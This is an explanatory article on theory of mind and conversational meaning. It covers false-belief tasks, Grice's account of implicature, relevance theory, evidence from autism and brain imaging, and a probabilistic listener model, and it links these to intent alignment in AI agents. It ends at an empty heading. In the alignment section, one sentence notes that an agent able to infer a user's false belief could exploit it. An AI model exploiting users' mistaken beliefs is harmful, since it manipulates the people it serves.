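# Theory of mind in conversational AI: inferring beliefs and intentions from what people say

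## Beliefs, intentions and the meaning of an utterance

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to someone, and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. People seem to use it even in ordinary conversation. Suppose Ruth asks her colleague Ben, "Did you finish the report?", and he answers, "I was at the dentist all morning." Ben hasn't literally said whether he finished the report, but Ruth concludes that he didn't and that he has given her a reason.

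When Ben said he spent the morning at the dentist, he meant something like "No, and here is why." For the reply to work, Ben has to believe that Ruth wants to know about the report, that she assumes people don't write reports at the dentist, and that she will look for a connection between her question and his answer. Ruth has to believe that Ben heard the question, is trying to answer it, and shares her assumption. Changing one of these beliefs changes the meaning. If they both know that Ben does his best writing in waiting rooms, the same words could mean "yes". If Ruth suspects that Ben misheard her, she learns nothing about the report and asks again.

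### Kinds of mental state

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978). They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who infers them can use them to make predictions. The word does not imply that anyone could write the theory down.

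A belief represents the world as being a certain way and can be wrong, whereas knowledge must be true. If Ruth knows that the report is due today, then it is due today. A desire concerns how someone would like things to be, so it is neither true nor false. An intention goes further than a desire because it involves being set on doing something, and people often want things they don't intend to pursue. Emotions, such as annoyance or relief, often depend on both beliefs and desires. Ruth may want the report, be annoyed, believe that Ben has had all week to write it, intend to send it to a client at noon, and not know whether it exists.

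People predict behaviour mostly by combining what they know of someone's beliefs and desires. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Neither the desire nor the belief would be enough to predict her behaviour alone. If she wanted the phone but thought she had left it in the car, she would walk to the car. Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour is harder, since she might also search her purse because she wants her keys or wants to look busy. Onlookers use whatever else they know to choose between these explanations.

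Children develop these abilities in stages. On a battery of separate tasks, preschoolers in North America and Europe show a consistent order of difficulty, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They find it easiest to grasp that two people can want different things, then that two people can hold different beliefs about the same situation, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can believe something false, and last that a person can feel one emotion while displaying another. In China, Japan and Singapore, children grasp ignorance before differences of belief. A good score on one task is therefore poor evidence about the others, and a single test is weak evidence that a person or a machine has a theory of mind.

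### Why the belief has to be false

Premack and Woodruff's experiment shows how hard it is to test for theory of mind. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four 30-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. They froze each tape near its end and gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose so he couldn't give her cues. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem in which the actor had to lift heavy cement blocks off a box.

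Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that Sarah believed the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they admitted that this experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and chosen the picture that completed it. Or she might have chosen what she would have done herself in that cage, which would require her to recognise what the actor wanted but not what the actor knew. People have since raised much the same two objections about language models, which are built to continue sequences.

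Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw that a better test would need to involve a false belief. Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose that there is chocolate in a basket, that Sally believes it is there, and that an observer predicts she will look in the basket. The observer may have worked out what Sally believes, or may have ignored her mind and relied on where the chocolate is. Both methods give the same answer when her belief is true, so correct predictions in such cases cannot show which one the observer used. The methods give different answers only when her belief is false.

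The false-belief task tests whether a child can recognize that someone else holds a false belief. In the standard story, Sally puts her chocolate in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the chocolate is there. A child who considers only where the chocolate actually is will say the box. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the task in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the Sally-Anne version for use with children with autism.

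Wimmer and Perner told children two stories about an object moved while its owner is out. According to the summary in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of psychological traits, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to where the owner would look in both stories. Among four- to six-year-olds 57% did, and among six- to nine-year-olds 86%. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location only about a fifth of the time.

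A later part of the stories gets less attention but bears more directly on conversation. In it, the owner wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Of the children who had understood where the owner would look, 85% also worked out that he would send his friend to the old place and his rival to the new one. Because the object really is in the new place, anyone who checked only his words against the facts would mistake his lie for honest advice and his honest advice for a lie. To tell which is which, the child has to combine what the owner believes with what he intends.

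Bloom and German emphasized two limits of the false-belief task. First, passing it takes more than a theory of mind, because the child must also follow two characters, remember two locations, and notice that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows, although nobody in that version has a false belief. Second, a theory of mind includes more than understanding false beliefs. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had not been present when it was put there. They were adjusting what they communicated to what the parent knew, a year or two before most children pass the standard task.

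Bloom and German concluded that we learn little about a child or an animal when it fails a false-belief test, but a good deal when it passes. That is reasonable for children and chimpanzees, who haven't read about the test. A language model may well have been trained on hundreds of articles about it, so how much we learn when it passes depends on how much the story differs from those in its training text.

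### Beliefs about beliefs

Ben chooses his reply based on what he thinks Ruth will take him to mean, so it already involves a belief about a belief. This is called a higher-order belief, and another example is what Ann thinks Bob thinks. Psychologists test for higher-order beliefs by adding a complication to the false-belief story.

Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she doesn't notice him. He will therefore look in the toy box. Ayla expects him to look in the drawer, because she wrongly believes he thinks the chocolate is still there. Children typically need another one to three years after they pass the simpler first-order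 task before they can say where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

A wrong answer to that question is ambiguous in the ordinary version of the story, because "the toy box" is both where the chocolate is and where Murat thinks it is. Arslan and colleagues therefore used a version in which the mother later moves the chocolate again, to the TV stand, while both children are away. Each level of reasoning then gives a different answer: the TV stand if a participant goes by the facts, the toy box if they give Murat's belief, and the drawer if they give Ayla's belief about Murat's. They tested 72 children aged five and six. Only 17% of the answers were correct, but 65% of the wrong ones were "the toy box" and 29% "the TV stand", so most wrong answers came from children who gave Murat's belief instead of Ayla's belief about it.

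Adults, too, become uncomfortable at about four embedded steps, according to Premack and Woodruff. That is roughly "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win" with another person added. If every remark required several layers of such reasoning, conversation would be exhausting, and it mostly isn't. Either people do the reasoning quickly and without noticing, or they often get by with less of it.

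### What the sentence means and what the speaker means

Linguists divide the study of meaning into semantics and pragmatics, and the exchange between Ruth and Ben fits this division. Semantics is the study of what words and sentences mean in the language itself. Anyone who knows English knows what must have happened for "I was at the dentist all morning" to be true. Pragmatics is the study of how context and the speaker's purposes add to or change that literal meaning. The boundary is not sharp, since a hearer needs to know who is speaking and when even to work out who "I" is and which morning is meant.

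The same sentence can serve different purposes. A pupil who tells the school secretary "I had a tooth out this morning" is explaining an absence, while someone who says it to a friend offering toffee is declining the toffee. The literal meaning is almost the same in both cases, but the speakers are addressing different questions and trying to communicate different things. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how hearers infer what a speaker is trying to communicate from the words.

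Pragmatics may not always involve theory of mind. People so often answer "did you do it?" by naming an obstacle that Ruth could have learned to take an obstacle as a no, and applied that pattern to Ben without considering his beliefs. The waiting-room case is harder to explain this way, because the meaning depends on something the two people know about each other.

### Conversational agents and alignment

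A conversational agent is a language model that developers have trained and deployed to converse with a user, with or without tools such as web search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook account of the several stages of training. In pretraining, the model receives passages from a collection of text that can reach trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After "I was at the dentist all", it should give "morning" a high probability and "giraffe" a very low one. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct next tokens more probable, and no human has to label the text. Pretraining makes the model good at continuing text, which is not yet the same as answering a question.

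Developers then finetune the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, followed by preference tuning. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they favour, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Many developers add a stage for mathematics and code that rewards correct answers directly, since a program can check them. This training doesn't require anyone to teach the model that people have beliefs. If the model has learned to take account of them, it may have done so because that helped it predict what people write or give answers they prefer.

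"Alignment" has several senses in this field. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish preference alignment, which fits answers to what users like, from value alignment, which ties a model to broad principles such as honesty and fairness, and from safety alignment, which sets hard limits on harmful output. Intent alignment, the most important sense here, means that an AI system tries to do what the person it serves wants it to do.

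Intent alignment also requires working out what someone means from what they say, as Ruth did. Suppose a user tells an agent with access to her files, "Delete the old drafts and keep the one I sent Maria." She believes she sent Maria the final version, but the email log shows that she attached an earlier one by mistake. She has a false belief, like Sally in the Sally-Anne story, but here the agent has to act on what it infers. An agent that follows her words literally keeps the earlier draft and deletes the final version. An agent that works out what she believes can see that her instruction would delete the version she wants to keep, and it can ask her before deleting anything.

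The first question is whether understanding speech requires reading minds, or whether convention and familiar patterns are mostly enough. The second is whether language models read minds, in any sense that would survive the objections to Sarah's 21 correct choices. The third is what either answer would mean for alignment. The answers depend on one another. If Ruth could have understood Ben from the pattern alone, then a model's ability to understand him is not evidence that it reads minds. And an agent that can tell what its user wrongly believes can correct the mistake, but it can also exploit it.

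## Speaker meaning and implicature

Ruth concluded that Ben hadn't finished the report, although he had only mentioned a dentist. Linguists call what a person intends to communicate with an utterance speaker meaning, and most work on it starts from a definition by Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on a child's skin can mean measles, but if the child doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken. Speech is like the bell, since people can mean things that are false. Grice thought that this second kind of meaning depends on somebody's intentions.

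To tell someone something, a speaker must intend more than to make them believe it. A person who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may want the detective to believe that the man did it, but hasn't told the detective anything, and the plan works only if the detective doesn't notice the intention behind it. So the speaker must also want the hearer to recognise the intention. Even these two intentions together aren't enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and wants her to see that he wants this. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, because the head would convince her whatever she thought he intended.

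Grice therefore added that recognizing the speaker's intention must help produce the belief. He compared showing Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man with showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought someone had drawn it to tell him something and wasn't just doodling.

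Under the resulting definition, a speaker means that something is the case if she intends the hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because he recognises it. The same analysis covers requests, where the intended effect is an action. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, and only the wave works by getting the driver to recognise what he wants. If Ruth had found an appointment card on Ben's desk, she might have guessed that the report was late, but Ben wouldn't have told her so.

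### From the words to the intention

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how hearers can work out what a speaker means when the words don't say it. People talking together usually have some common purpose, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle, and listed more specific expectations, or maxims, under four headings:

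- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice thought these expectations also apply outside speech. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

Speakers constantly break the maxims, and a hearer who assumes that they are still cooperating can learn a lot from how they do it. In one of Grice's examples, a man planning a trip asks another where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be much use, so he concludes that the other man doesn't know the town and won't guess. In another example, a tutor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular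 attendance. The tutor knows the student's work and that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the tutor thinks the student is no good at philosophy and doesn't want to say so in writing.

What the tutor conveys in this way is an implicature: something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer must infer and the speaker can cancel. Grice gave a general pattern for working one out. For Ben's reply, it goes roughly like this:

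1. Ben said that he was at the dentist all morning. (Ruth gets this from the words.)
2. Taken literally, that doesn't answer the question about the report. (No mental state so far.)
3. Ben heard the question and is trying to give a useful answer. (Attributes an intention.)
4. His reply is a useful answer only if he thinks that the dentist kept him from finishing. (Attributes a belief.)
5. He expects Ruth to see this, because he thinks she also assumes that people don't write reports at the dentist. (Attributes a belief about her beliefs.)
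6. He has said nothing to stop her from drawing the conclusion. (An observation about what he said.)
7. So he intends her to conclude that he hasn't finished the report. (Attributes an intention about her beliefs.)

Four of the seven steps attribute a mental state, and two of those concern what Ben thinks or wants Ruth to think. None of them establishes whether the report exists. Ruth can infer what Ben means, but she also has to trust him to conclude that it is true.

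Ben can add "but I finished it last night" to cancel the implicature without contradicting himself, whereas "I finished it last night, but I didn't finish it" is a contradiction. Context can also cancel it, for example if he and Ruth both know that he writes in waiting rooms. Rewording usually won't remove it, so Ruth would have drawn the same conclusion from "I spent the whole morning having a tooth seen to". The implicature may also be vague, since Ben might be asking for sympathy or for another day, and might not have decided which.

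Grice was more cautious about psychology than this list suggests. He wrote that it must be possible to work out a conversational implicature by argument, but that a hearer may grasp it intuitively. In the earlier paper he had denied wanting to fill our talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". The seven steps show why Ruth's conclusion is reasonable, but not that she reached it by anything like them. Most of the dispute about mindreading (using one's theory of mind on a particular person) is about whether hearers go through such steps in their heads.

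### Requests, irony and lies

How much a hearer needs to know about a speaker's mind depends on what the speaker is doing. *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) examines sentences that people use to perform one act by way of another. For example, "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wishes, but is mainly a request. "Can you reach the salt?" is similarly a question used to make a request. The hearer may notice that the speaker can already see the answer, that being able to reach the salt is a condition for passing it, and that someone eating potatoes may well want it. He only has to attribute to the speaker a desire and an intention to satisfy it by making it known. Since people ask for things with "can you" every day, he may not need to think even about that desire and intention.

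An ironic speaker means something other than what he says. In Grice's example, a man's friend, X, has betrayed his secret to a business rival, and the man says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about it. His listeners know that he doesn't believe this, and that he knows this is obvious to them. Unless the remark is pointless, he must mean something else, most obviously the opposite.

If the same man says the same sentence to someone he thinks hasn't heard about the betrayal, he is lying. The sentence is false and he disbelieves it in both cases, so the difference between the joke and the lie is what he thinks the listener knows.

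| What the listener knows | What the speaker thinks she knows | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|---|
| About the betrayal | About the betrayal | Being ironic |
| Nothing | Nothing | Lying, probably with success |
| About the betrayal | Nothing | Lying to someone who knows better |
| Nothing | About the betrayal | Being ironic to someone likely to take him literally |

When a speaker says something the listener knows is false, she has to decide whether he is joking with her or trying to fool her. To do that, she has to judge whether he thinks she knows the truth. Sullivan, Winner and Hopfield (1995), in *How Children Tell a Lie from a Joke*, found that children's ability to tell the two apart was associated with their ability to say what one person thinks another doesn't know. A sarcastic tone or a raised eyebrow often makes this reasoning unnecessary, but a typed message has neither.

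Speakers can also deceive without saying anything false. If Ben did spend the morning at the dentist but had finished the report the night before, and wants to keep that to himself for a day, his reply is true but misleading. Ruth makes the ordinary inference and forms the belief he wants her to have. To catch him, she has to consider an intention he is hiding. Grice's definition covers only intentions the speaker wants the hearer to recognise, so catching a deceiver takes a wider kind of mindreading than understanding what a speaker means.

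### Relevance theory

The maxims are a loose collection, and Grice admitted that he found questions about relevance exceedingly difficult. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built their own account around relevance in their 1986 book *Relevance*. In their technical sense, an utterance's relevance increases with the worthwhile conclusions the hearer can draw from it and decreases with the effort needed to draw them. By speaking, a speaker gives the hearer reason to expect that the utterance is worth this effort and is as relevant as the speaker is able and willing to make it.

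The hearer can therefore consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is as relevant as expected. Ruth has just asked about the report, so "no, and here is why" comes to mind almost at once, and she stops there because it answers her question. If she and Ben both know that he writes in waiting rooms, "yes" may come to mind first. She doesn't have to notice that Ben has broken a maxim, which is an advantage if the theory is meant to describe what people do in the moment before they reply.

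Relevance theory also treats irony differently. Suppose an overcautious driver is about to pull onto a main road that is empty apart from a cyclist on the horizon, and his passenger says, "There's something coming." Her remark is true, so she hasn't broken the maxim of quality, and she doesn't mean the opposite. According to relevance theory, she is echoing the sort of thing the driver would think, and mocking it. To understand her, he has to recognise the thought as his own and work out her attitude to it, which again involves a thought about a thought.

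Critics object that nobody can measure relevance in this sense, so nobody can predict when an interpretation is relevant enough to end the search. This is a serious weakness because it lets defenders explain almost any interpretation after the fact. Probabilistic models of conversation are easier to prove wrong because they quantify a similar trade-off.

The theory keeps Grice's idea that hearers recover intentions. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson (2002) argue that interpretation is ultimately an exercise in mindreading. They propose that people interpret speech with a dedicated comprehension module, a mental mechanism with its own principles, rather than just the general ability they would use to explain why a woman is searching through her purse. Such a mechanism could be much faster than deliberate reasoning about someone's beliefs. Mazzarella (2016) notes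 in *Pragmatics, modularity and epistemic vigilance* that, until recently, theorists had assigned pragmatics to the mind's general-purpose reasoning.

### Does understanding require mindreading?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The words of an utterance usually leave open what the speaker means.
2. What settles the matter is what the speaker intends to convey.
3. A hearer understands an utterance only if she identifies what the speaker means.
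4. She can do this only by attributing intentions to the speaker, and often beliefs as well.

If all four premises are true, understanding most utterances requires mindreading. Premise 1 is hard to deny after the example of the dentist. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is easy to accept too quickly. A hearer might arrive at exactly what the speaker intended without thinking of it as anybody's intention, just as Sarah the chimpanzee might have picked the right photograph without any idea of what the actor knew.

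Young children are an obvious problem for premise 4. Two-year-olds hold conversations, but most children can't pass the standard false-belief task until they are about four. Grice's definition seems to demand far more than two-year-olds can do. Ben *intends* Ruth to *recognise* that he *intends* her to *believe* something. That is four nested mental states, not counting Ruth's own thoughts about them, and Premack and Woodruff put the most that adults can comfortably follow at about four.

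A defender can answer that false-belief tasks are a bad test of what a two-year-old needs to understand a speaker. When her father tells her "your shoes are by the door", she has to work out what he wants, and he usually isn't mistaken about anything. Daniela O'Neill's two-year-olds were already responding to what their parent had seen, since they named and pointed to a toy more often when the parent hadn't seen where it went. Another answer is that the dedicated module could let a child recognise what speakers are trying to communicate before she can reason about beliefs in general. Richard Moore (2017), in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, argues that Gricean communication needs much less nesting than the usual reading of the definition suggests. With these replies, a defender can keep a modest version of premise 4, on which small children attribute simple desires and intentions,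 but has to give up the idea that every hearer goes through something like the seven steps.

But hearers may mostly rely on convention and habit. Grice allowed that some forms of words normally carry an implicature without any special context. A man who says he went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door will surprise his listeners if he later reveals that the house was his own. They could have learned that "a house" usually means someone else's house much as they learned the word "tortoise". Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko (2023) similarly argue in *Non-literal language processing* that hearers choose between the senses of ambiguous words, and work out whom a pronoun refers to, so often that full mindreading every time would be inefficient.

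Habit explains the usual cases better than it explains exceptions, such as Ben's writing in waiting rooms. Ruth could learn an exception for Ben, and another for people who don't know about Ben, but a set of exceptions that depended on what each person knows would begin to look a lot like a theory of mind.

Some evidence also suggests that even routine implicatures take effort. In *Some Utterances Are Underinformative*, Bott and Noveck (2004) asked people to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true if "some" means "at least some" and false if it implies "not all". People took longer when they answered "false", so the implied meaning doesn't seem to come automatically. But they may not have spent the extra time on mindreading, since the experiment gave them hardly any speaker to reason about.

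Adults sometimes ignore what a speaker knows even when they are well aware of it. In *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), participants hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag. A "director" who didn't know what was in the bag then told them to move objects around a grid. When she said "move the tape", she could only mean a cassette tape that both of them could see. Even so, 71% of participants tried to move the bag at least once in four such instructions. In a second experiment, participants made the same kind of mistake when they believed the director was wrong about what was in the bag.

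Listeners do better in other experiments. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role of Perspective in Identifying Domains of Reference*, tracked people's eyes while they followed instructions such as "pick up the big duck". A listener might see a big and a small duck and a big and a small box, with one of the boxes hidden from the speaker. Only the ducks differed in size from the speaker's view, so "big" was already a clue that she meant a duck, and listeners used it early. Paula Rubio-Fernández (2017), in *The Director Task: A Test of Theory-of-Mind Use or Selective Attention?*, points out that people can do well on such tasks by attending only to the objects that both parties can see, without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of mindreading, and poor performance may be a failure of attention. The tape experiment does establish that having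 a theory of mind doesn't guarantee using it, which matters for machines as well as people.

The philosopher Bart Geurts rejects premises 2 and 3. In *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019) he argues that people take on commitments by speaking, and that the basic facts about communication are social, not psychological. When Ben tells Ruth that he was at the dentist and lets her conclude that the report isn't finished, he commits himself to acting in line with both being true. She can hold him to both, whatever he privately thinks. This explains why "but I didn't intend you to believe me" is a poor excuse, and why people can sign contracts and deal with bureaucrats and strangers without much insight into the other party's mind.

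Ruth still can't tell what Ben has committed himself to until she sees how his answer bears on her question. Geurts can reply that this depends on common ground, meaning what the participants take themselves to share as known or accepted, and not on anyone's private thoughts. That reply works for ordinary irony, where everyone openly knows about the betrayal and so nobody takes "a fine friend" as a commitment. It works less well when the listener knows about the betrayal and the speaker wrongly thinks she doesn't. He has tried to commit himself to a falsehood, and she can see this only by considering what he believes about her. A commitment account can therefore explain much of conversation without mindreading, but not cases where people are mistaken about what they share.

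### Evidence from autism and the brain

If understanding depends on mindreading, people who find mindreading hard should have trouble with particular kinds of speech. Francesca Happé (1993) tested this in *Communicative Competence and Theory of Mind in Autism*, using predictions from relevance theory. A simile such as "he was like a lion" can be taken literally, so it should need no theory of mind. To understand a metaphor, a listener should need to recognize what the speaker intends, and to understand irony, what the speaker thinks about a thought. Happé grouped autistic participants by whether they passed no false-belief tasks, only first-order tasks, or second-order tasks too. As predicted, those who failed all the tasks managed similes but struggled with metaphors, and only those who passed the second-order tasks did well on irony.

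The groups were small, and later work points to a simpler explanation: language skill helps people with both figurative speech and false-belief stories, so it could explain much of the correlation between them. Courtenay Norbury (2005), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Metaphor*, gave Happé's metaphor task to 94 children with communication impairments and a comparison group. Passing first-order false-belief tasks did not ensure that a child understood metaphors, and knowledge of word meanings was a better predictor. Kalandadze, Norbury and colleagues (2018), in *Figurative Language Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, combined 41 studies. Autistic participants did worse than controls overall, by a little over half a standard deviation, but the difference was small and not statistically significant in studies that matched the groups on language ability.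 The gap was also larger for metaphor than for irony, the reverse of what Happé's ordering would suggest.

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for mindreading without asking people questions about minds. In *People Thinking about Thinking People*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) compared stories about someone's false belief with stories about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Readers of both have to keep an outdated representation apart from the facts, but the representation belongs to a mind only in the false-belief stories. Researchers now use this comparison to locate a "theory of mind network", the brain regions that respond more to the false-belief stories.

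Hauptman and colleagues asked whether non-literal language engages this network. They collected 74 imaging experiments with 1,430 participants, each comparing metaphor, irony, indirect speech or another of ten phenomena with a more literal control. They checked the 825 reported peaks of activity against maps of the theory-of-mind network, the language network and a general network for demanding tasks. They built the theory-of-mind map from 198 people's responses to the belief and photograph stories. On average, a peak lay at a spot that belonged to the theory-of-mind network in 19% of the people mapped, to the language network in 17%, and to the general network in 11%. They found six clusters where the experiments agreed, four mainly in the language network and two in the theory-of-mind network.

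Non-literal language seems to draw on mindreading, along with a good deal of ordinary language processing. Hauptman and colleagues had too few studies of each phenomenon to determine whether irony needs more mindreading than metaphor. The non-literal sentences may also have been harder to read, which could explain the extra activity in the language network. Activity in a brain region during a task also doesn't show that the region is necessary for it.

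Literal language seems to need the theory-of-mind network much less. Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, scanned 43 people while they listened to stories, dialogues and an expository text, or watched silent animations and films. The theory-of-mind network tracked anything rich in mental states, with or without words, but the expository text only weakly. This counts against the view that hearers use the same mindreading for every sentence.

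Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, also found evidence against an overlap between language processing and theory of mind. By contrast, *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, found several regions active both when people process sentences and when they reason about minds in nonverbal tasks. Much of that overlap could come from averaging across participants. The two networks are adjacent and their exact positions differ from person to person, so the same spot on an averaged brain may belong to the language network in one participant and the theory of mind network in another.

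None of this rules out Sperber and Wilson's module. Researchers find the theory-of-mind network by having people read stories and think about a character's false belief, not recognise what someone is trying to tell them. If people have a specialised mechanism for recognising communicative intentions, it might well lie outside that network, and could even be part of the language network.

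## A probabilistic model of the listener

Grice's account explains why Ruth is entitled to conclude that the report isn't finished, but not how confident she should be. That confidence can be calculated with Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a family of probabilistic models that began with one Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. The listener considers each situation the speaker might be describing, estimates how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words in that situation, and uses those estimates to infer the situation. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) presents RSA as replacing Grice's maxims with a single assumption, that speakers choose the words that do the most good for the least effort.

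The usual test case is scalar implicature. "Some" is weaker than "all" on the same scale, and a speaker who picks the weaker word often implies that the stronger one doesn't apply. Someone who says "some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, although the sentence would be literally true even if they all were.

### Two listeners and a speaker

In the formulas below, u is an utterance and w is a possible state of the world.

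1. Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w)
2. Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^α
3. Pragmatic listener: L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so you calculate the right-hand side for every option and then scale the results to add up to 1. P(w) is the probability of state w before anyone spoke. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if utterance u is true in that state and 0 if it is false, so the literal listener just rules out the states where u is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead a literal listener to the true state, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly. When α is close to 0, the speaker picks almost at random among true utterances, and when it is large she nearly always picks the most informative one. The third formula is Bayes' rule. Only the pragmatic listener represents a real person, and the other two are simplified figures in that person's reasoning.

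Suppose Ben has looked at all three apples in a bowl and tells Ruth, "Some of the apples are red." Before he speaks, Ruth thinks that either some but not all of the apples are red or all of them are, and she considers the two equally likely. Ben could have said "some" or "all".

A literal listener who heard "some" would give each state a probability of 1/2, and one who heard "all" would be certain that all the apples are red. Suppose α is 1. If all the apples are red, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so Ben says "some" with a probability of 1/3. If only some are red, "all" is false and he is sure to say "some". Ruth therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4. If α is 4, the weight of "some" in the all-red state drops to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Ben would then say it with a probability of 1/17, and Ruth's confidence in "not all" rises to 17/18.

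Ruth infers "not all" because Ben would probably have said "all" if it were true. Her inference assumes that he knows the colour of every apple, but the calculation doesn't require "not all" to be part of the meaning of "some".

### What the speaker has seen

Now suppose Ruth knows that Ben has looked at only two of the three apples, and that both were red. The third is as likely to be red as not. When Ben is unsure of the state, the model has him average the logarithm of L₀ over the states he considers possible. Given "all", L₀ is 0 for the state in which only two apples are red, so the average is minus infinity and Ben can no longer say "all". He will say "some" whatever colour the third apple is, so Ruth learns nothing about it from his choice.

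| Ben's knowledge | α | Chance he says "some" if not all are red | Chance he says "some" if all are red | Ruth's probability for "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen all three | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Has seen all three | 4 | 1 | 1/17 | 17/18 |
| Has seen two, both red | any | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Whether the same sentence about the same bowl carries an implicature therefore depends on what the speaker knows. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) tested whether people interpret "some" this way. Fifty people read short stories about a speaker with three objects. In one, letters to Laura's company almost always have cheques inside, and three letters have arrived. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three, depending on the version, and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 in bets among zero, one, two and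 three cheques, and then bet on whether Laura knew the exact number.

When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet far less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, they didn't bet significantly more on two cheques than on three. These comparisons leave out 45 of the 150 trials, in which participants weren't confident enough that Laura knew, or didn't know, the number of cheques. Even after hearing that she had looked at just two letters, participants bet $35 on average that she knew the number, perhaps because they thought she could have found out some other way.

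A second experiment, with another fifty people, in which Laura gave a number, is harder to explain without the model. If she has looked at two letters and says that one has a cheque inside, there can't be three cheques, because she would have said "two" if both letters had one. But there could be a second cheque in the unopened letter. Participants bet more on one cheque than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. A listener who dropped the implicature whenever the speaker was ignorant would not show this pattern. Some linguists think that grammar supplies the "not all", and they could add a rule for ignorant speakers, but they would need a more elaborate account of the results with numbers.

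Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.96. Goodman and Stuhlmüller had fitted two parameters to the data, an α of 3.4 and a base rate of 0.62 for cheques. That base rate is low for something that "almost always" happens. However, the correlation was still 0.95 when they included every trial and used the expectations that participants had stated.

This is good evidence that people can use a speaker's knowledge to interpret even a routine word like "some", but weaker evidence that they usually do. Laura announced how much she had seen, and the experimenters asked about her knowledge in every trial, which may have drawn attention to it. The people who reached for the bag with the hidden tape also had the information they needed, but many didn't use it.

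The model also assumes that whatever the speaker has seen is common knowledge. In this form, it can't handle the case of the man who calls X "a fine friend" while wrongly believing that the listener hasn't heard about the betrayal.

### Guessing the speaker's purpose

A listener may be unsure both what is true and what the speaker is trying to communicate. Goodman and Frank discuss a speaker who says that her kettle cost a thousand dollars. She might want to tell the listener the price or how she feels about it. Hardly any kettles cost that much, so someone reporting the price would rarely say this, but someone complaining about the price could well say it. A listener who considers the possible prices and purposes together will conclude that the kettle was too expensive and that the speaker is annoyed. Versions of the model that add more kinds of feeling also predict when people will take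 a remark as ironic.

Researchers can also subtract a penalty for utterances that are long or hard to produce, which quantifies a trade-off like the one in relevance theory.

### Alternatives, levels and processes

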